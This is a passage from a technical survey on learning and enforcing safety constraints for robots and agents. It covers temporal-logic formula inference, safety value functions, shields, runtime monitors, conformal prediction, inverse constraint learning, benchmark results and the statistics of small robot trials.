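The paper's experiment used a wheeled robot with limited speed that could drive and turn but not slide sideways. The demonstrator was a simulated point that could move in any direction, so the experiment was also a small test of transfer between bodies. The robot had to make progress toward a goal without hitting any of eight fixed and four moving obstacles. In 145 simulated runs and 15 on a real robot, the barrier function stayed positive and the robot hit nothing, although two of the real runs timed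 out before the robot reached the goal.

The theorem cannot account for this success because its assumptions do not hold. Frequent replanning probably helped, since the demonstrator supplied a new path every 0.25 seconds. Akella and colleagues also wrote the robustness measure for this task by hand. The measure in their general proof equals 0 wherever a basic condition holds, which would shrink the tube to nothing for many formulas. A later paper, *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), also uses tubes in space and time.

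### One filter for several robots

Relearning the value function for each body takes a lot of training. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains one value function for several robots that takes a description of the robot's body as part of its input. For each link of the robot's arms, the network receives the position, orientation and velocity, along with the directions and distances to parts of the scene. The same network can then handle arms with different numbers of joints and give the same scene different values for different robots.

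The tests used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The researchers put a drink carton in the way, and the task planner did not account for it. The margin was the measured distance to the carton, so CrossSafe did not have to infer the rule. Each filter was trained on four robots and tested on those four and the fifth. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

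| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five robots it had not trained on and slightly increased them on the fifth, the Piper. Even with the filter, half of the runs ended in a collision. The Franka-Panda is the hardest test of transfer because its arms have seven joints and all the others have six. The filter lowered its collision rate by less than six percentage points.

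Training on more robots slightly reduced collisions on new ones. Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the other four, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four robots. On the robots used in training, the single-robot filters had a slightly lower collision rate, 37.6% compared with 39.8%. The task completion rate fell from 32.2% without a filter to 29.4% with a filter on new robots and 23.7% on robots used in training.

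Collisions were common even on familiar robots, so transfer is not the only problem. One possible cause is the discount factor, which stayed at 0.9. The filter makes 25 decisions per second, so a collision one second ahead has a weight of only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. As the fourth section showed, a discount factor this low can make states that inevitably lead to failure look safe.

### Giving the constraint in words

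In another project, the same researchers kept the robot fixed and varied the rule (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). Their filter receives camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot-control model encodes both, and a single safety value function is used for all the sentences.

In two of the tasks, a simulated arm moved a block or wiped up dirt while avoiding the named objects. In the others, it stacked blocks in a given order. The researchers compared the language filter with separate filters for each rule, using 50 scenes per task. The table covers the versions that worked from images.

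| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Three blocks: grasped in the right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Three blocks: full stack built | 0% | 34% | 52% |
| Four blocks: grasped in the right order | 0% | 50% | 64% |
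| Four blocks: full stack built | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The language filter was better at following the order for stacking blocks than at avoiding objects. In the wiping task, it prevented few collisions and also kept the arm from doing most of the wiping. In the stacking task, the filter did not have to track the order, because the input sentence changed at each stage to name the next block. Something outside the filter was therefore tracking the order, as an automaton would.

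To test whether the filter followed the sentence, Tabbara and colleagues used scenes with one named object and one unnamed object, and steered the arm toward each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects the filter had not been trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished those it should avoid from those it could touch. New block colours caused less trouble, and the arm still grasped three blocks in the right order in 82% of runs.

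The filter used the sentence to identify which object mattered, but the training margin was still a measured distance. For a rule such as "don't spill anything", a person or a model has to judge which states are failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that didn't. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. GPT-5.5 recognised 91% and 53%. Several others labelled almost every image safe. Newer models may do better, but a value function trained on labels like these would treat many failures as safe.

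## What does each approach guarantee?

Research on learned constraints uses words such as "safe" and "guaranteed" for three different claims:

- The learned constraint matches the intended one.
- The agent satisfies the learned constraint.
- The agent is safe in the world.

Safety in the world follows from the other two claims only if the intended constraint covers every harm that matters and the agent obeys it in reality, not just in a model. The learned constraint doesn't have to match the intended one exactly, since a constraint that is too strict still protects people as long as the agent can obey it. ILCL's peg task shows that learning a mostly correct rule does not guarantee compliance with the true one, because the agents still broke the true rule in most runs with steeper holes. Most proofs in this field establish only one of the three claims.

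### What a fitted formula guarantees

An exact search guarantees that its formula accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one, and that no smaller formula does. The formula may still misjudge a new trace. The service robot's two labelled traces, for example, produced the formula "no delivery at the first step". When the recordings may contain errors, the guarantee is weaker even for the recorded traces, since the formulas of Fahim and colleagues only have to fit one possible version of most traces.

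More data helps if the traces are independent samples of the situations the agent will meet. A formula that misjudges 1% of such traces fits m of them with probability 0.99ᵐ. With 31.4 million candidates, as in Roy and Huang's search with the larger size limit, about 2,020 labelled traces are enough to eliminate, with 95% probability, every candidate that misjudges at least 1% of traces. But a remaining candidate could still misjudge all the rare dangerous cases. The calculation also requires unsafe traces, because safe demonstrations never eliminate the formula *true*.

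### Why small formulas are hard to find

Finding the smallest formula can take impractically long. In *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) study whether any linear-temporal-logic formula up to a given size accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones. A computer can quickly check a proposed formula, which puts the problem in the class NP. The problem is also NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

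The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be made true or false so that every clause holds, into a set of traces. One example in the paper has the clauses "a", "b or not a or not c", and "not b or c". For each variable, such as a, the translation uses two conditions, a and a′, where a′ stands for "a is false". Each trace repeats a single step forever.

| Conditions at every step | Label | Condition that makes "a or b or c" true |
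|---|---|---|
| a, a′ | good | a |
| b, b′ | good | b |
| c, c′ | good | c |
| a | good | a |
| b, a′, c′ | good | b |
| c, b′ | good | c |
| none | bad | – |

The size limit is five, enough for three conditions joined by two "or"s. A formula that mentions neither a nor a′ has the same truth value on the first trace as on the empty one, so it can't separate them. The formula therefore needs a condition from each pair, and the size limit allows only one per pair. Choosing a or a′ means making the variable true or false. Here "a or b or c" fits all the traces, so making all three variables true solves the puzzle. Most of the proof shows that less obvious formulas of the same size, such as "if a and b have the same truth value, then c", also imply a solution.

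NP-hardness describes the worst case, and solvers often do well on small problems. On difficult data, though, a learner must either run for a very long time or lose the guarantee of finding the smallest formula. Gradient descent and genetic search don't offer that guarantee on any data, and they may not even find a formula that fits.

The difficulty comes from combining conditions. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that the problem is NP-complete when the formula may contain any number of binary operators, such as "and" or "until". The problem is easy for linear temporal logic if that number is fixed in advance. Chains of the other temporal operators add little variety, since "eventually always eventually p" means the same as "always eventually p". However, the true rule may need more binary operators than the limit allows.

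Learning automata instead of formulas is also computationally hard. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) cites Gold's 1978 proof that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. It also cites Pitt and Warmuth's 1993 result that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an automaton within any polynomial factor of the smallest size.

### Planners and shields

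Given a formula, a planner can guarantee that an agent obeys it in a model of the world. The strategy of Watanabe and colleagues, for example, is guaranteed only in a game where the robot and its surroundings take turns. Real fish and robots move continuously and at the same time, so someone has to translate their movements into turns and label the places that contain coral. The guarantee no longer applies if the fish can do something the game leaves out, or if a reef is unlabeled.

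A shield gives a similar guarantee while the agent is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds the shield automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a simplified model of the environment, and the shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it also works with an untrained neural network. It needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, which is unavoidable, according to the paper, if the permitted actions depend on the environment.

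The model may include random outcomes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user chooses the probability with which the safety property must hold. For a worst-case guarantee, an adversary chooses the outcomes that would otherwise be random. A shield with this guarantee would hardly let a car move if its brakes occasionally failed.

### Why a monitor can enforce "never" but not "eventually"

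A runtime monitor checks each action as the agent proposes it. If a payment assistant has a daily limit, the monitor can add up the payments and block any that would exceed the limit. But it can never detect a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation may still come at a later step. Blocking the payment would prevent a violation, but it would also stop agents that would have confirmed.

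*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a general version of this for monitors that can allow, refuse or replace an action before it takes effect. The monitor must prevent every violation without interfering with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway. This is possible only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes certain after a finite number of actions. The monitor must also be able to detect when an action would make a violation certain.

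To enforce a safety property, the monitor blocks each action that would complete a violation. For any other rule, some endless sequence of actions breaks the rule even though the agent could still have complied after every step. The monitor can't interfere at any of those steps, so it allows the whole sequence. This result builds on *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which characterised the rules that monitors can enforce on computer programs.

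Rewriting the rule as "never make a second payment before confirming the first" makes it a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by refusing the second payment. The monitor still can't make the agent confirm the first. A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the original rule, but only if payments can be delayed.

Ray's proof also assumes that refusing an action has no effect on the world. This is reasonable for a payment, but a car keeps rolling if a monitor refuses every command. At (d = 2, v = 3), our braking car has not yet broken "always d ≥ 0", but no refusal can prevent the crash. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and works out which rules remain enforceable. To enforce this rule on a car, the monitor has to intervene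 before the car enters the unsafe set, which requires a safety value function or a planner that looks ahead.

### Value functions and safety for all time

An exact safety value function gives the strongest guarantee about behaviour. From every state where V(s) is at least 0, some action leads to another such state, so the agent can stay safe forever. The guarantee holds only if the modelled dynamics, including any disturbances, are correct and the margin function describes the real failure set.

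A neural network solves the equation only approximately, and small errors can add up. Suppose a state's learned value exceeds the smaller of its margin and the next state's learned value by at most 0.01. An agent that starts at a value of 1 can lose up to 0.01 per step, so the equation guarantees a non-negative margin for only 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps per second. In practice nobody knows such a bound for the whole state space, and if the dynamics come from a world model, its errors add to the total. The barrier theorem of Robey and colleagues covers all time, but only if someone checks its conditions after training.

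In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) note that learned values tend to be least accurate where training data are scarce, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. They instead measure the errors and adjust the threshold using a form of conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a bound that the next error will stay within with a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose a model predicts where a car will stop, and in nine test drives its predictions are off by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 30 centimetres. The bound is the k-th smallest of the n past errors (here, n = 9), where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

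For 80%, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the bound is 15 centimetres. For 90%, k is 9 and the bound is 30. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method can't give a finite bound.

This works even if the model is wrong, because it relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the ten errors, nine old and one new, is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest.

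The 80% is an average over all the drives that might come next. If one drive in ten is on ice, the error could exceed 15 centimetres on every icy drive without contradicting the guarantee.

### Conformal prediction for inferred formulas

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, apply this method to the verdicts of a learned formula. Instead of one label, each new trace gets a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A later paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, uses a simple score to build these sets. For a trace with robustness ρ, the label "good" has the score −ρ and "bad" has the score ρ, so a high score means that the formula contradicts the label. The method calculates the scores of the true labels in held-out data and chooses a threshold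 as above. If the threshold is 0.02, the sets look like this:

| Robustness of the new trace | Score of "good" | Score of "bad" | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | good |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | good and bad |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | bad |

Li and colleagues also use a version of the method during training, which pushes the formula toward small sets. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a block in a basket without breaking a constraint. In a harder task, it had to put in block A and then block B. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 1.25% to 0.5% in the first task and from 5.4% to 2.2% in the second.

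The formula for the harder task was "block A stays inside a certain box from step 24 to step 38". It doesn't mention block B, although the task was to put in both blocks in order. Li and colleagues explain that block A's position was enough to classify the recordings accurately. But the formula would be useless as a rule for an agent, because the agent could satisfy it and still leave block B on the table. The conformal guarantee doesn't catch this, because it only covers new traces that resemble the old ones. An agent trained to satisfy the formula would produce different traces, so exchangeability would no longer hold.

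The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to good and bad traces. If 5% of all traces are bad, the formula *true* correctly labels 95% of them. With a 90% target and enough data, the method would almost always return only the label "good", missing every bad trace while still meeting its target. Calibrating each label separately avoids this problem, and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) takes up this approach. But a 90% guarantee for bad traces needs at least nine held-out bad traces, which safe demonstrations can't supply.

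The guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers a whole set of formulas instead, and it doesn't identify which of them is accurate.

#### When the new data are different

Wang and colleagues address the case where the mix of traces changes between calibration and use, but the correct label for any given trace does not. They weight each calibration trace by the ratio of how common such traces are in use to how common they are in calibration. If foggy drives make up 10% of the calibration data but 40% of later drives, each foggy drive gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each clear drive gets 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

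Weighting reduces the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With 10 foggy and 90 clear drives, it is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 weighted drives are about as informative as 50 unweighted ones.

The proof assumes the weights are exactly right, but Wang and colleagues have to estimate them from the distances between neighbouring traces. Their threshold formula also leaves out the "+ 1" for the new trace. With ten equally weighted traces and a 90% target, the formula would give the ninth-smallest score, which has a coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. With hundreds of traces, the difference is negligible. In their tests, the weighted and ordinary methods gave almost the same results, so the experiments don't show that the weights helped.

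### Conformal prediction for safety filters

The steps of a trajectory aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Huriot and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the bound after each step, much as Cao and Bansal's filter adjusts its radius. Their filter, ACoFi, works as follows:

1. The learned value function scores the action that the task policy proposes.
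2. After the action, ACoFi uses the next observation to calculate a corrected score, and records how much too high the first score was.
3. From these past overestimates it chooses an allowance, which it aims to exceed in only a share α of steps.
4. The task policy keeps control only if its next action scores above the allowance plus a margin. Otherwise the filter switches to the learned safe policy.

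Let α₁ be the starting value of the adjustable error rate and λ the size of the corrections. After T steps, the share of steps on which the allowance was too small differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ).

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this share is at most 29% after 100 steps, 11.9% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. So in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a state with too low a learned value on at most about 10% of steps.

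The bound is on an average over steps, not on the safety of each run. If every run lasts 100 steps and ends with five bad steps and a crash, only about 6% of steps are bad, which is well within the limit. The learned value function also defines what counts as a bad step. If it gives a high value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, the filter may record no error until just before the crash, or until the crash itself. The safe policy isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the guarantee "soft". In two simulated navigation tasks, ACoFi still had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold.

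### Safety without identifying the constraint

Another approach is to leave the constraint uncertain and allow only what every plausible constraint allows. Qadri and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, inverse constraint learning recovers the demonstrator's unsafe set instead of the failure set. With limited data, the method of Chou and colleagues can identify some states that every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) also identifies states that every such constraint allows, and treats only those as guaranteed safe.

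Suppose the rule is "never let the distance d fall below c" for an unknown c, and the demonstrator's lowest distance was 3. An agent that stays at 3 or more is then certainly safe, even though c is unknown. If the demonstrator passed up a better route with a lowest distance of 1, every distance up to 1 is certainly unsafe. These conclusions can be wrong if the rule also depends on speed.

#### Mixtures of safe demonstrators

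In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result that doesn't require knowing the rewards or the dynamics. Each demonstrator follows a safe policy, and the method describes a policy by its expected totals of certain features, with later steps counting for less. For example, if the features are minutes of speeding and number of close passes, driver A might average 1 minute and 4 passes per trip, and driver B 3 minutes and 2 passes. A policy that averages 2 minutes and 3 passes is halfway between them, so it must be safe too.

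The proof takes one line. Let f(π) be the list of expected totals for policy π, and suppose the unknown constraint is φ · f(π) ≤ ξ, with unknown weights φ and an unknown cap ξ. If f(π) is a mixture of the demonstrators' totals, with shares λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1, then

φ · f(π) = Σ λᵢ (φ · f(πᵢ)) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξ = ξ.

For example, with weights of 2 and 1 and a cap of 8, driver A has a cost of 6, driver B has a cost of 8 and the policy in between has a cost of 7. The same argument works for any number of constraints. The demonstrators have to be safe, but they don't have to be good at their tasks.

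The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who averages 1 and 2, even though this driver seems safer than both A and B, because the method doesn't assume that lower totals are better. If the features were mirror checks and shoulder checks, lower totals would be worse. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe. Every policy outside the set breaks some constraint under which all the demonstrators' behaviour would have been optimal for some rewards.

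The guarantee applies only when the cost is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one driver always passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the only feature is sideways position. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle has the same average position as an equal mixture of the two drivers. The theorem doesn't rule this policy out, because the cost of a collision isn't a weighted sum of positions. With one feature for each place on the road, the collision would show up as time spent in a place that neither driver entered.

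The constraint also limits an expected cost, not the cost of each run. If the cap is 0.1 crashes per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten satisfies it. A cap of zero would make this a hard constraint, but a limited number of recordings can't establish that the average cost is exactly zero.

When the averages are estimated, the theorem guarantees that any excess over the cost cap will probably be small. For example, with 10 features, three constraints, 20 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total cost is 10. About 1,400 recordings from each demonstrator are then enough to keep the excess below 0.5 with 95% probability.

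Learning a reward from the demonstrations can't replace this method. Suppose a short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a long route has a reward of 9 and no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time. Any learned reward that makes this policy optimal must be equal for the two routes. Always taking the short route is then optimal too, although its cost is twice the limit.

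### Assumptions and weak points

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula search | Correct traces and labels | The smallest formula that fits the data | Too few traces, or one wrong label |
| Planner or worst-case shield | Correct model and labels | The agent obeys the formula in the model | An event the model leaves out, or a missed hazard |
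| Runtime monitor | Refusing an action has no effect on the world | "Never" rules hold in every run | "Eventually" rules, or momentum |
| Exact value function | Correct dynamics and failure set | The agent can stay safe for all time wherever V ≥ 0 | An unmodelled disturbance |
| Neural value function | Good coverage by the model and data | No safety guarantee without a bound on its errors | Unfamiliar states, or errors that add up |
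| Barrier function checked after training | Known dynamics and dense samples | The agent can stay inside the learned set | A failure inside the set, or an incomplete check |
| Conformal labels for a formula | New traces exchangeable with the old ones | The true label is in the set with the chosen probability | A change in behaviour, such as training on the formula |
| Adaptive conformal filter | A corrected score after each step | A long-run average error rate, judged by the learned value | A wrong value function, or short runs |
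| States that every fitting constraint allows | Correct form of constraint | Those states are safe | A rule that depends on something else |
| Mixture of safe demonstrators | Safe demonstrators, and costs that are weighted sums of the features | Expected costs stay within the unknown caps | A missing feature, or a limit on single runs |

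## How are the two approaches evaluated?

Researchers usually test a formula learner by checking whether it found the right rule, and a safety value function by checking whether an agent that uses it stays safe, so the results are hard to compare. Most of the usual measures can also look good when the method has failed.

### Measures for learned formulas

If researchers generated the demonstrations from a known formula, they can check whether the learned formula means the same thing. "Always no lava" and "not eventually lava" are equivalent despite their different wording, while "x₀ never happens" and "x₀ does not happen at the first step" look similar, but only the first rules out x₀ at later steps. For linear temporal logic, a computer can check equivalence by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. Formulas with learned thresholds almost never match the original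 exactly, so it is more useful to measure how often the two formulas classify trajectories differently and to identify those trajectories.

The learned formula can also change with the amount of data. In one test from *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), the task was to reach *a* and then *b*. With a sample size of 10, the learner returned "*b* eventually happens with a probability above 97%". With larger samples, it added that *a* eventually happens with a probability above 94%. The second formula is closer to the task, but it still doesn't require *a* to come before *b*.

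When nobody knows the true formula, researchers measure classification accuracy on held-out trajectories. Wang and colleagues use the misclassification rate, the share of trajectories whose robustness has the wrong sign for their label. A formula with a low rate can still be unusable as a rule, as the formula that ignored block B showed.

With several classes, a trajectory can be classified correctly even if it violates a formula its class should satisfy. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* gives each class a list of formulas to satisfy or violate, and assigns a trajectory to the class whose list it contradicts least. Suppose class A should satisfy φ and violate ψ, and class B should do the reverse. If a trajectory from class A has robustness −0.1 for φ and −0.3 for ψ, it misses A's requirements by 0.1 and B's by 0.3. The classifier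 correctly picks A, although the trajectory violates φ. The paper therefore also reports how often trajectories satisfy the formulas that their class requires.

The third common measure is the violation rate, the share of an agent's runs that break the true rule. Cho and colleagues report a rate of 7.8% for ILCL's example formulas, counting only runs that satisfied the learned formula. Measured this way, the rate can show that a formula is too lax but not that it is too strict, since a formula that allowed only a single safe path would score 0%. The reward gives some indication of strictness. Under the four example formulas, the agents earned between 69% and 97% of the expert's reward.

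### Measures for value functions

For a small problem, researchers can compute the exact unsafe set and compare the learned set with it. A false-safe error means calling an unsafe state safe, and a false-unsafe error is the reverse. The table gives the results of Nakamura and colleagues for their simulated car, as shares of all states.

| Input to the value function | Correctly safe | False-safe | False-unsafe | Correctly unsafe | F1 |
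|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position and margin | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% | 0.987 |
| Camera images | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 0.984 |

The F1 score here is 2S/(2S + A + B), where S is the share of states correctly called safe, A is the share wrongly called safe, and B is the share wrongly called unsafe. It weights both errors equally, although wrongly calling a state safe can cause a crash and wrongly calling one unsafe usually causes unnecessary braking. The function with the higher F1 score called 5% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 1.4% for the function that used images. The image-based function is better if wrongly calling a state safe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly calling one unsafe.

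But the image-based policy avoided the obstacle from slightly fewer starting states. A value function can label states well and still lead to poor actions, so an evaluation needs to test the behaviour as well as the labels.

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, researchers run the agent with its filter and count violations. This count means little without the task completion rate, because an agent can avoid violations by never moving. In the block-lifting test, for example, the agent committed fewer violations with the stricter risk critic but left most runs unfinished.

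The results also depend on which runs are counted. In the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues ignored missed grasps and continued until each policy had grasped the bag 15 times. This isolates spilling, but the results would not show whether a filter made the robot miss the bag more often.

### Frequency, severity and duration

The violation rate counts a run as failed even if the agent breaks the rule for only one step. Average robustness can hide a severe violation, because many good runs can offset it. Cho and colleagues also report the average shortfall, which counts a run with robustness ρ as −ρ if it violates the rule and as 0 otherwise. Here are three imaginary agents with 100 runs each.

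| Robustness of the runs | Violation rate | Average robustness | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 in all 100 | 100% | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 in 99, −5 in one | 1% | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 in 50, −0.1 in 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |

The second agent has the lowest violation rate and the highest average robustness, but also by far the worst accident. Its average shortfall is the same as the third agent's, so the violation rate and average shortfall together still don't show how bad its worst run was. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting how much of the bag each run spilled. The badly trained policy often spilled about 85% of the sweets without the filter. With it, the worst run spilled 24%, and the other three runs with a spill lost less than 5% each.

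Other tests add up a cost over all the steps of a run, so they also measure how long violations last. Suppose each step in a hazard has a cost of 1. An agent that enters a hazard for one step in every run has a violation rate of 100% and an average cost of 1. If it instead spends 100 steps in a hazard in one run out of ten, the violation rate drops to 10% but the average cost rises to 10.

### The 2022 benchmark for constraint inference

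*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common set of tests for inverse constraint learning. The benchmark adds a known constraint to each environment, so researchers can check whether a learner has found it. They can't check this with recordings of real drivers, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. The benchmark then trains an expert that knows the constraint and, by default, keeps only the expert's runs without violations.

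Five of the environments are simulated machines with a limit on their position. Three walking robots, for example, may go no more than three units backwards, the same limit as in the tests of Anwar and colleagues. A cart balancing a pole earns up to ten times as much reward on the left but may go only 0.015 units that way. In two further environments, a car drives through traffic reconstructed from recordings of German highways. In one, it must stay at or below 40 metres per second, and in the other, it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars.

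Liu and colleagues compared four learners. GACL subtracts a penalty from the reward when the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses it as a constraint. MECL is Anwar and colleagues' method, and VICRL, which also appears in the SafeQIL results, is Liu and colleagues' own. Each cell shows the violation rate, followed by the "feasible reward".

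| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Cart with pole | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
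| Highway, speed limit | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method was best in every environment. VICRL earned the highest feasible reward in four of the seven environments, but it still broke the constraint in 59% of runs with the swimmer. GACL had the fewest violations on the highway, but it also had by far the lowest reward, and its cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods.

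The paper defines feasible reward both as the reward before the first violation and as the reward from runs without any violation. A run that first violates a constraint at the last step keeps nearly all of its reward under the first definition and none under the second.

The benchmark also includes four small grid worlds, where the researchers could draw the learned constraints on a map. Most learners closely matched the expert's behaviour, but their constraints differed clearly from the true ones and usually forbade too many cells. Testing an agent only on the expert's task therefore can't show whether it has learned the true constraints. A new task that leads through the wrongly forbidden cells would expose the error.

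Liu and colleagues also added violations to the demonstrations of the walking robot Half-Cheetah. As the share of flawed demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%, the learners broke the constraint more often. MECL handled the flawed demonstrations best, but it also did much worse at 80%. A limited amount of random noise in the dynamics did little harm, and some noise even helped MECL and BC2L by making their constraints stricter.

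The highway limits are not realistic safety standards. The researchers tried a speed limit of 35 metres per second, but many cars in the recordings were already going faster at the start. At the average speed of about 30 metres per second, the recommended two-second gap would be 60 metres. Even an agent given this rule performed badly, because it often drove off the road to keep that distance. The benchmark's 20-metre gap is only two-thirds of a second at that speed, so an agent can get a perfect score while tailgating.

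### Later tests

Later researchers extended these environments with limits on speed, leg rotation and thigh angle, and with random and adversarial disturbances, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Others designed their own tasks, such as Kim and colleagues' maze and the four ILCL tasks.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* tests SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments with built-in safety costs. The tasks range from circling within boundaries to pushing an object past obstacles. People provided the demonstrations, but the researchers knew the true safety cost of every step.

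But some of SafeQIL's advantage on the goal task may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on, SAC. The two older constraint learners build on a different algorithm, PPO. Without any constraint learning, SAC had an average cost of 49 on that task, compared with 57 or 61 for PPO, depending on PPO's settings.

### What small trials can show

In the block-lifting test of Nakamura and colleagues, the arm toppled a block in 18 of 50 runs without a filter and in 10 of 50 with the Latent Safety Filter. The difference is 16 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is

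√(0.36 × 0.64/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/50) ≈ 0.088,

and the 95% confidence interval is 16 ± 17 points, or roughly −1 to 33. The filter may have helped a lot, but these totals don't quite rule out that it did nothing.

However, the filtered and unfiltered runs seem to have used the same 50 starting positions, so results for each position could be more informative. The published totals are consistent with the filter preventing eight failures and causing none, or preventing 13 and causing five. A useless filter would produce a result at least that one-sided less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 10% of the time in the second.

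The Skittles test was smaller but more conclusive because the effect was larger. Spills fell from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, a difference of 47 percentage points with an interval of about 15 to 78.

A result of zero failures is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

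| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Other formulas give slightly different limits. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), for example, uses a two-sided interval that allows 28% after ten runs.

Comparing two methods takes many more runs than most robot experiments include. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, an experiment needs about 356 runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. The same calculation gives about 120 runs per filter for violation rates of 36% and 20%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about individual tasks, because ten runs leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

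Graded scores can reduce the number of runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a test for such scores that lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where establishing a difference took 80 runs with pass-or-fail results but 18 with a continuous score. Robustness could serve as such a score, but comparing averages could still miss the rare disaster in the table above.

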